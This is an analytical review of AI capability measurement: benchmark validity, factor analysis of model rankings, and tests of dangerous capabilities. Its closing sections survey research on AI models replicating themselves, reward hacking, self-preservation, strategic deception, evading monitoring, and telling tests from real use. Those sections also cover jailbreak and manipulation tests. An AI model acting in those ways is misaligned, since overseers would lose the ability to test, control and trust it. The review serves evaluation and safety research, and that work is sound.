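Jo and Wilson compared several theories on real data by giving seven open models eight tasks from two existing benchmarks, with several wordings of each question. The two theories usually ranked the models in a similar order, but item response theory separated some models that had nearly the same accuracy, and needed fewer questions to do so. One model had the same accuracy on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but its estimated ability was higher for word categories because those questions were harder.

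They also tried two theories that divide capability into separate skills, as an ability profile does. The first attributed much of the models' poor performance at recommending films to weak social reasoning. The second added world knowledge as a skill, which could account for some of the poor performance instead, and the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly even though their answers were the same. Reading GPT-5's profile as a list of separate facts is therefore risky, because a different division of abilities could have changed several of the scores.

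All these theories assume that mistakes are random, which is more reasonable for people than for language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists, cites evidence that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question, and the same people usually write all the questions in a similar style, so adding more questions won't remove errors caused by that style.

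Jo and Wilson argue that prediction and explanation complement each other, and that a score used to make claims about scientific progress needs an explanation. They are responding to the view that a benchmark only has to predict real-world results, such as accidents or satisfied users, and that nobody needs to know the hidden ability behind them. Someone with an economic or protective purpose might well take this view. Jo and Wilson's reply seems right, but in making it they concede that how much theory a tester needs depends on the tester's purpose.

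### Can a human test measure a machine?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop interpreting AI scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but the number wouldn't be a pulse. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both their paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

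They argue that a psychological test includes both its questions and a way of interpreting the scores, and that psychologists develop both by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so its answers may relate differently to the abilities the test is meant to measure. Those abilities may also be a poor description of how the model works.

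Sühr and colleagues propose checking for measurement invariance. A test is invariant if test-takers with the same level of the trait it measures have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If a person and a model reason equally well but the model has seen the question before, the model is more likely to get it right, so the test isn't invariant.

"A Definition of AGI" includes a reading question that probably measures something different in GPT-4 than in people. It asks for the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who couldn't answer would probably struggle to read at all. GPT-4 got no credit for letter questions like this one, but full marks for writing clear and well-organised text. It processes text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so its failure points to a much narrower problem than poor reading.

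Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar difference in a test of spatial working memory. Players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to open a box they already know is empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had this record because they would otherwise have retained nothing between turns. Several still scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw only images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. The models' low scores therefore often reflected trouble interpreting images rather than the forgetting that lowered people's scores.

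These results support Sühr and colleagues, but their objection applies less to ability tests than to personality tests, where they have direct evidence of failure. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, and Lin cites their finding that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, so the score means little. But if a model solves a new mathematics problem, the solution is correct regardless of how the model produced it. The objection matters when a tester infers something else from the success, such as that the model can also do whatever people who solve such problems can usually do.

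An older objection is that developers can cheat. Chollet pointed out that they can work out how to solve the tasks in an intelligence test themselves and build the solution into a program, as one programmer did with analogy puzzles in the 1960s. Today a model can also pick up answers from its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions and adding similar ones. This should catch a model that has memorised answers, though it may not catch one that has practised heavily on a single type of puzzle.

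Processing speed and working memory, which together count for a fifth of the AGI score, are especially hard to transfer from people to models. A person's response speed is evidence about their mind, but Jo and Wilson note that a model's speed often depends on the hardware, the network and how many other people are using it. Someone could raise a model's AGI score by moving it to faster chips. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, say that "processing speed" and "working memory" are "not very insightful" for AI.

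### Checking the relations between abilities

One reply to the objection is to test whether the theory holds for machines. In their 1955 paper on construct validity, Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a concept such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to other concepts and to observable things, which they called a nomological network. Freiesleben (2026) applies the idea to language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, using CHC theory as the example.

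A researcher would first write down what the theory predicts, for instance that reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores but be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. She would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into scores for the broad abilities, and check whether the scores of many models follow the predicted pattern. If two benchmarks are both meant to measure sequence completion, the same models should do well on both.

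If the predictions fail, either the benchmarks are bad or the theory doesn't fit AI, and the data alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning how to validate them. That is sensible for now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks could never discover that CHC theory doesn't fit AI.

Freiesleben argues for starting with a theory of human intelligence because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a researcher intends, so the technical meaning should begin close to the ordinary one. The network may later have to change. He also argues that researchers don't have to show that reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside a model. The word only has to help them describe and predict what the model does.

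*A Definition of AGI* can't pass or fail this check yet, because correlations require many test-takers and Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 4 out of 10 for working memory, but that gap is weak evidence of a mismatch because many people have uneven profiles too.

Most designers of AI benchmarks provide much less evidence than Freiesleben asks for. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only about half offered evidence of construct validity, and an argument that the tasks resembled real ones could count as evidence. Only 35.2% were compared with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the simplest way to start checking a network. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most cases readers couldn't tell whether one model had really beaten another.

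Bean and colleagues also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks measured something defined as a combination of several abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately and testing for unrelated skills that could distort the result, such as following a strict answer format. Their example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers.

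### Rating the task instead of comparing test-takers

Zhou and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by measuring what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. In a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and one has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds, because one has to realise that Sally has a false belief, and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

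The researchers checked that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, then had it apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They tested 15 language models and plotted how each one's success rate fell as the demands rose. The plot is similar to METR's curve, but uses a scale of difficulty instead of hours. Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities which, unlike the hidden abilities in item response theory, doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

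A tester can compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will succeed and to explain a failure. If there were only four scales, for example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Zhou and colleagues found that their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than standard methods did, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

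Some of the scales rate features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. Remote Labor Index projects with many parts are harder for the same reason. Familiar questions can make a model look more able than it is, because it may remember the answers. Zhou and colleagues rate volume and familiarity separately, so they can avoid mistaking either for a difference in ability.

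When Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to common benchmarks, they found that many measured something other than what their designers had claimed. Some required abilities they weren't supposed to test, and others had too few questions at some levels of difficulty. They also found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves its logic and, more surprisingly, its understanding of other minds. A single average score would have hidden this difference.

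The scales still depend on human judgement about what makes a task demanding. A model may do badly on a task for a reason that none of the 18 scales covers, as GPT-4 did with missing letters. But researchers can use the scales to make predictions and check whether they are right, which they can't do with the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean.

That makes the scales useful for more than scientific theory. An employer could compare the demands of a job with a model's abilities before paying for a trial, and a threat assessor could do the same with the steps of an attack. They would choose different tasks to rate, depending on their purpose, but use the same scales. But so far, Zhou and colleagues have tested their predictions only on benchmark questions. Nobody has shown that the scales can predict whether a client will accept a 29-hour project or whether a novice will succeed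 in a laboratory.

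## Whether these tests rank models differently

The purpose behind a test would matter much less if every test ranked models in the same order. The best model at science questions would also be the best at office work, hacking and mazes, and the second best would come second at all of them. An employer, a government and a psychologist who wanted to know which model was most capable could then all use the cheapest test. A single dimension, called the general factor, would account for nearly all the differences between models.

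There is good evidence for something like this. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares two ratings of the same 53 models, one from the Epoch Capabilities Index and one from Chatbot Arena, which relies on votes by users who compare two anonymous answers. The correlation between the ratings was 0.93. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 means that they show no such relationship, and −1 means that one falls steadily as the other rises.)

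In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did.

### Factor analysis in a small example

Suppose four models take two academic tests and two tests of paid work, with these invented scores:

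| Model | Science | Mathematics | Office work | Customer service | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 27 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| B | 41 | 29 | 51 | 39 | 40 |
| C | 49 | 61 | 59 | 71 | 60 |
| D | 87 | 83 | 77 | 73 | 80 |

All four tests rank the models in the same order. The averages alone account for about 92% of the variation in the scores, so someone who knew only the last column could guess most of the table fairly well. A weaker pattern, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, is that models B and C do ten points better on paid work than on the academic tests, while A and D do ten points worse.

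Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, looks for hidden dimensions that would explain such patterns. The first factor here would be close to the average, and the contrast between academic and paid work might be a second. Unlike an average, factor analysis gives each test a loading, which describes how closely its scores follow a factor. It also separates the variation that tests share (common variance) from variation specific to one test.

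With only four models, the second pattern, or factor, could easily be due to chance. Parallel analysis checks for this by running the same calculation on random data of the same size. Researchers keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in the random data.

### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks measure anything that a general index misses. Zhu took data from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on July 6, 2026, and kept 421 configurations, each one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic. These were GDPval, two tests of work with software tools, and a test of banking tasks. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. The main analysis used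 only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and numerical thresholds in advance:

| Prediction | Required result | Actual result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The first factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of the variation in it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the date trend weakens the first factor | Its share falls by at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points | No |
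| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor, which all the benchmarks share | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | A clear improvement overall, and on most of the four benchmarks | Error falls by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

Release date matters because progress over time can look like a general ability. Phone cameras and batteries have both improved for years, so phones with better cameras tend to have better batteries, but a good camera doesn't make a battery last longer. Similarly, AI companies might improve their models' programming and science skills separately, and newer models would still be better at both.

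When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop was just short of the 15-point threshold, so Zhu reported the prediction as failed. The near miss means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. But parallel analysis still kept one factor after the date trend was removed, so the benchmarks share more than a common trend over time.

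The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu then forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But so did a hard programming test that Zhu had classified as scientific and a knowledge test that penalises invented answers, and both had higher loadings than two of the economic benchmarks. The factor may have more to do with how models work through a task than with whether anyone pays for it. Desai and colleagues also found that some benchmarks with a similar format or scoring method agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

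For the final prediction, Zhu hid each of four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted clearly better than the average for three of the four benchmarks. For the fourth, τ²-Bench, which tests tool use, the interval for the improvement included zero.

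The small advantage of using three factors instead of the average depends on the prediction method. Zhu found it with ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and discourages extreme weights. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, using three factors increased the error by 0.18 to 0.23. Ridge regression is the more sensible choice, because the tree-based methods also predicted worse than it did from the average alone, and 96 configurations may be too few for them. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, and the increase in error with tree-based methods is several times larger than the improvement with ridge regression.

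Even if the advantage is real, it isn't specific to economic benchmarks. Three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. Zhu also left the other economic benchmarks among the eleven predictors, so the test doesn't show how well academic scores alone would predict economic ones. It is hard to explain why the first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores, far less than the simple average did. That factor may be less stable than its large share of common variance suggests.

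The study covers one leaderboard on one day. Zhu's own file records date the plan 59 minutes before the data, but they are weaker evidence than a public registration, because Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards. Still, the main result doesn't depend on narrow margins. The average correlation between the twelve benchmarks was 0.79 and every pair was positively correlated, so someone who only wants to rank models gains little from an economic benchmark.

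### How large is the general factor?

Zhu modelled the date adjustment on Kearns's earlier study of model size, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of open models. One factor explained 72% of common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement but much of it remained.

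How much the first factor dominated also depended on the scale of the scores. When Kearns used a scale that stretches differences near the bottom and top of the range, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 37% and 14% of common variance, whether or not the analysis included size. Zhu had at first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to the correction for size, and chose the 15-point threshold partly for that reason. When Zhu tried a similar scale on the newer data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%, so no single percentage describes how large the general factor in AI is.

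*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the general factor may be weakening. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40–60% in human intelligence tests. On four benchmarks, the main dimension's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The drop would be consistent with companies increasingly specialising. But the later group had only four models, and models released close together differ less in overall ability, so chance differences have more influence.

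Larger studies also find some structure beneath the general factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers, although simpler structures did almost as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second dimension that another researcher called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

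Tests based on psychological theory fit the same pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. Their own tests of reasoning, spatial memory and rule-switching correlated positively with those benchmarks but also measured something the benchmarks did not. A psychologist would care about that additional information, even if it hardly changed the overall ranking.

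### What a ranking can't show

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't show whether any one model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a government required safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on customer service, because such a model could run telephone scams. No model in the invented table would need them. If every model improved by ten points on that test, C and D would cross the threshold, but the correlations and factors would stay the same because the calculation first subtracts each test's average.

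Two tests can also rank models in the same order but show different amounts of improvement. In OpenAI's results, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly at software engineering but by a wide margin at exploiting recently disclosed flaws. Similarly, even if GDPval and the Remote Labor Index ranked every model identically, an employer would get very different estimates from them of how much work GPT-5 could do.

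Krakauer points out that a test contributes nothing to a factor analysis once all the models score near its maximum, because their scores hardly vary. A threat assessor might find that result the most worrying. If every leading model could guide a novice through making a virus, they would all need safeguards, even though a test of that ability would be useless for ranking them.

Rankings matter directly if a developer judges a model's danger by what it adds to the models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models whose weights anyone can download. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge, Beam scored 62.4%, compared with 78.2% for the best model in the comparison. These results show that releasing Beam adds little danger, but not whether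 the models already available are safe.

A general factor also describes only the tests used to derive it. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks was designed to measure help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, so their high correlations can't show that dangerous capabilities follow the same factor. Researchers have to check that directly.

### Hazardous knowledge and cyberattacks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early check in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then compared the general score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons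 or attack computers.

Ren and colleagues gave models a lower safety score for having more hazardous knowledge. These scores had correlations with general capability of −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, so hazardous knowledge rose strongly with general capability. In 2024, a government could have learned a lot from ordinary benchmarks about which models had the most hazardous knowledge.

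*The LLM Mirage* (2026) notes that WMDP mainly measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a procedure. This difference may matter, because in Active Site's laboratory trial, models that did well on written virology questions gave novices no clear advantage in the lab. No study appears to have tested enough models in such trials to calculate a correlation between general capability and uplift.

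More recent evidence suggests that even written tests of biological and chemical danger may rank models differently. *FUSE* (2026) ranks 12 models by hazardous knowledge in these fields, resistance to harmful requests, and the severity of harm when safeguards fail. The correlation between knowledge and severity was 0.47, but the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.85, so the two rankings could be almost unrelated or very similar. Determining which would require a study of more models.

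There is less evidence on cyberattacks because developers publish few comparable scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for results on four tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Of the models it surveyed, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had any, which is far too few for a useful correlation. WMDP scores cover many more models, but WMDP tests knowledge, and knowing how an attack works is much easier than breaking into a hardened system. It is still unknown whether the ability to break into such systems correlates with the general factor.

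### Persuasion and refusals

Early results suggested that persuasiveness rises with general capability too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that more capable models posed a greater risk in a test of persuading and manipulating people. Later work found that the relationship depends heavily on the task.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In most of the tests, another AI model played the person to be persuaded. The researchers measured general capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. Eight of the persuasion tests gave reliable rankings:

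| Task | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Change a model's view on a matter of opinion | 0.90 |
| Write a case for one of two arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get a model to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Con a model into donating money | −0.04 |
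| Convince a model of a false claim | −0.57 |

The correlation between two tests' rankings of the models averaged only 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation (the codeword, donation and false-claim tasks).

Refusals explain much of this. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, and Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its attempts on the false-claim test it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. In attempts that supported the false claim, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

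The tester's purpose therefore affects the ranking even when the task stays the same. A tester studying how the released model behaves could count refusals as failures and rank GPT-5.6 Sol near the bottom, while a threat assessor could exclude refusals and rank it near the top using the same paragraphs.

Willingness to cause harm doesn't seem to follow the general factor the way hazardous knowledge does. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety when given a chance to misuse dangerous tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), general capability correlated at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, still correlated at 0.72 with jailbreak resistance after adjustment for capability.

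Refusals explain only part of the disagreement over persuasion. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded direct refusals and empty answers, the average correlation between tests rose only from 0.25 to 0.34. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from indirect refusals, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections, and some may reflect real differences in skill. The tests used a small AI model in place of a person, so they might rank models differently with human participants.

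The tests agreed least on the strongest models, which are the main concern of safety policies. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and zero among the five strongest (interval −0.16 to 0.19), though five models are a small sample. A developer can't assume that a new model poses no manipulation risk because it did badly on one manipulation test, or that it is dangerous because it did well on a general index.

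## Dangerous capabilities that public benchmarks leave out

A model's general ranking is poor evidence of whether it could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, so evaluators have to test for such abilities directly. The EU has published a list of capabilities that could create large-scale risks, and researchers have used it to check which of these capabilities the best-known public benchmarks test.

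### The EU's list of capabilities

The list is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026.

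The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), has fourteen capabilities, which fall into roughly three groups:

- Abilities that could do harm directly: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights; and manipulation, persuasion or deception.
- Abilities that could make a model hard to control: operating autonomously; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; and automating AI research.
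- General abilities that could contribute to either: learning new tasks, long-term planning, handling images and sound, using tools, and controlling physical systems.

Companies that sign must consider these capabilities when they identify risks, but they don't have to test for each one separately. They do have to assess four specified risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The list of capabilities has no thresholds, so a tester can't learn from it how well a model must plan before its planning is dangerous.

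The audit used thirteen capabilities instead of fourteen. It lacks the one about fundamental rights, perhaps because the audit appeared only a month after the final Code and followed an earlier draft. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the Code's negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give fundamental rights equal weight, and notes that the four specified risks barely mention those rights. The omission doesn't affect the audit's counts for the other thirteen capabilities.

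### Sorting 194,955 questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) first listed 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, based on the companies' public documents. They kept five that seemed most likely to be relevant to the Code and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts. The largest of the six are MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

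The researchers used a language model to label which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each of the 194,955 questions tested, because there were too many to label by hand. To choose the model, they had experts label 597 questions and compared three models' labels with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

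| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make things up) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| CBRN | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues gave all six benchmarks equal weight and found that, on average, 61.6% of each one's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. A question could count in several categories. They concluded that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the Code requires, and that developers are "flying blind" about whether dangerous abilities are emerging.

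### What survives the objections

The large numbers in the audit are less trustworthy than the small ones. The model labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination because it counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, a standard that would make almost any exam a hallucination test. It also labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of academic questions. It labelled exactly the same number in that benchmark as tests of hallucination, so it probably gave most of the questions one standard set of labels. Prandi and colleagues instead took the harmful-use figure as a sign that the benchmark's designers gave harmful use a high priority.

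MMLU and BBQ together supply 89% of the questions. The audit's figure of 115,700 for MMLU appears to include about 100,000 practice questions that come with the dataset, since the exam itself has only about 14,000. Weighting all benchmarks equally keeps these two from outweighing the others, but it doesn't correct the labels.

The comparison with human experts can't show whether the model recognised rare topics. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concern CBRN, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the agreement scores reflect common categories such as bias. I still believe the counts of zero are right, or nearly so, because I wouldn't expect a commonsense quiz or a stereotype test to test whether a model can copy itself.

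The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct connection with safety. But cyberattackers and AI researchers both write code, which is why METR builds its time horizon largely from software tasks. The zero for AI research is therefore partly a result of leaving out coding tests. Including them would have helped less in measuring the ability to carry out cyberattacks, since GPT-6 Astra's modest gain at software engineering came with a sevenfold gain at exploiting flaws.

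The audit also leaves out tests by SecureBio, although they appear in its own list of what OpenAI and Anthropic used. Its count of 17 CBRN questions therefore covers six benchmarks, not everything those companies tested. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR, but reply that these tests are not part of any standard public accountability. That supports their point about the public record, but not the claim that developers lack information about their models' dangerous capabilities.

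The figure for harmful manipulation is misleading in the opposite direction. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of the questions bear on it, but that figure includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. Similarly, 813 of their 844 questions on loss of control concern "misalignment", and most of those test the knowledge of ethical theories needed for philosophy exams.

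The evidence therefore supports a narrower finding than the one announced. The general benchmarks that developers most often publicised in 2025 barely tested the abilities that worry regulators most, so scores on them provide almost no evidence about those abilities.

### Public tests outside the six

The six benchmarks are a small part of what exists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, had been public for more than a year when the audit appeared.

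Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on a much larger collection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) comes closest, sorting 40 benchmarks by the risks they cover. Six of them mainly concern autonomy and control, including self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. The self-replication benchmark, RepliBench, dates from April 2025, four months before Prandi and colleagues found no questions on the subject. None of the 40 benchmarks tests whether one agent's failure can spread through a group of agents, or whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises its history to save space.

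In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. They concede that coverage is uneven and that some harms may be missing. However, each risk has some public tests.

However, their safety score measures propensity, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon does well even if it knows exactly how to help. Users of the dashboard can bring in capability through a formula,

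score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. With s at 80, c at 60 and w at 0.5, the result is the square root of 80 × 40, or about 57. If c rises to 90, it drops to 28. The general index has to stand in for dangerous capabilities here, which is reasonable for hazardous knowledge but not for persuasion. A column headed "CBRN" on such a dashboard may therefore tell a government little about what a thief who stole the model could do with it.

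Emmerson and colleagues also let users score a model only on its worst response to each item across several rewordings and simulated situations, which lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. The lower score is more useful for threat assessment because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) presents a newer test that goes further into the categories the audit found empty, covering self-replication, CBRN knowledge and evasion of monitoring. It splits self-replication into smaller tasks and combines the success rates. The result depends heavily on how the tester combines them. A model that succeeds at each of five stages 80% of the time has an average of 80%, but it completes the whole sequence only 33% of the time if the stages are independent.

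### How good is the evidence on loss of control?

Even where tests exist, they can be weak evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs to rate. For each pair, three of the researchers separately rated construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The majority rating was final.

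One "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautious ratings made it weak and mostly reasonable ones made it strong. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property and checked how a stricter or more lenient rater would have changed the verdict:

| Property | Studies | Verdict | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
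| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal that looked right in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
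| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly to highly plausible |

None of the 25 external validity ratings was "reasonable". Many of the experiments put a model in an artificial crisis or told it to pursue a goal above all else, so it may have been role-playing. The two self-replication studies were better designed but reached opposite conclusions, and neither showed a model keeping copies of itself running despite realistic obstacles.

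Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the evidence, not the probability. Most of the verdicts are weak because the experiments were limited, not because models passed a demanding safety test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a test would reveal the ability 95% of the time and never gives a false positive, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the test is so artificial that it would reveal the ability only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%.

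They also argue that better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly. The most realistic test of whether a model can escape, for example, would be to let it try on the open internet. The existing evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and such evidence can quickly become outdated. Uuk and colleagues found slightly more evidence against models having situational awareness than for it, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that this has made testing before release harder.

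The argument has a limit, because if weak evidence never counted against a danger, it would justify spending money on any danger. Uuk and colleagues use the severity of losing control to justify more research, but they accept that studies can count against a property. They also discuss the criticism that research on scheming models resembles the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behavior.

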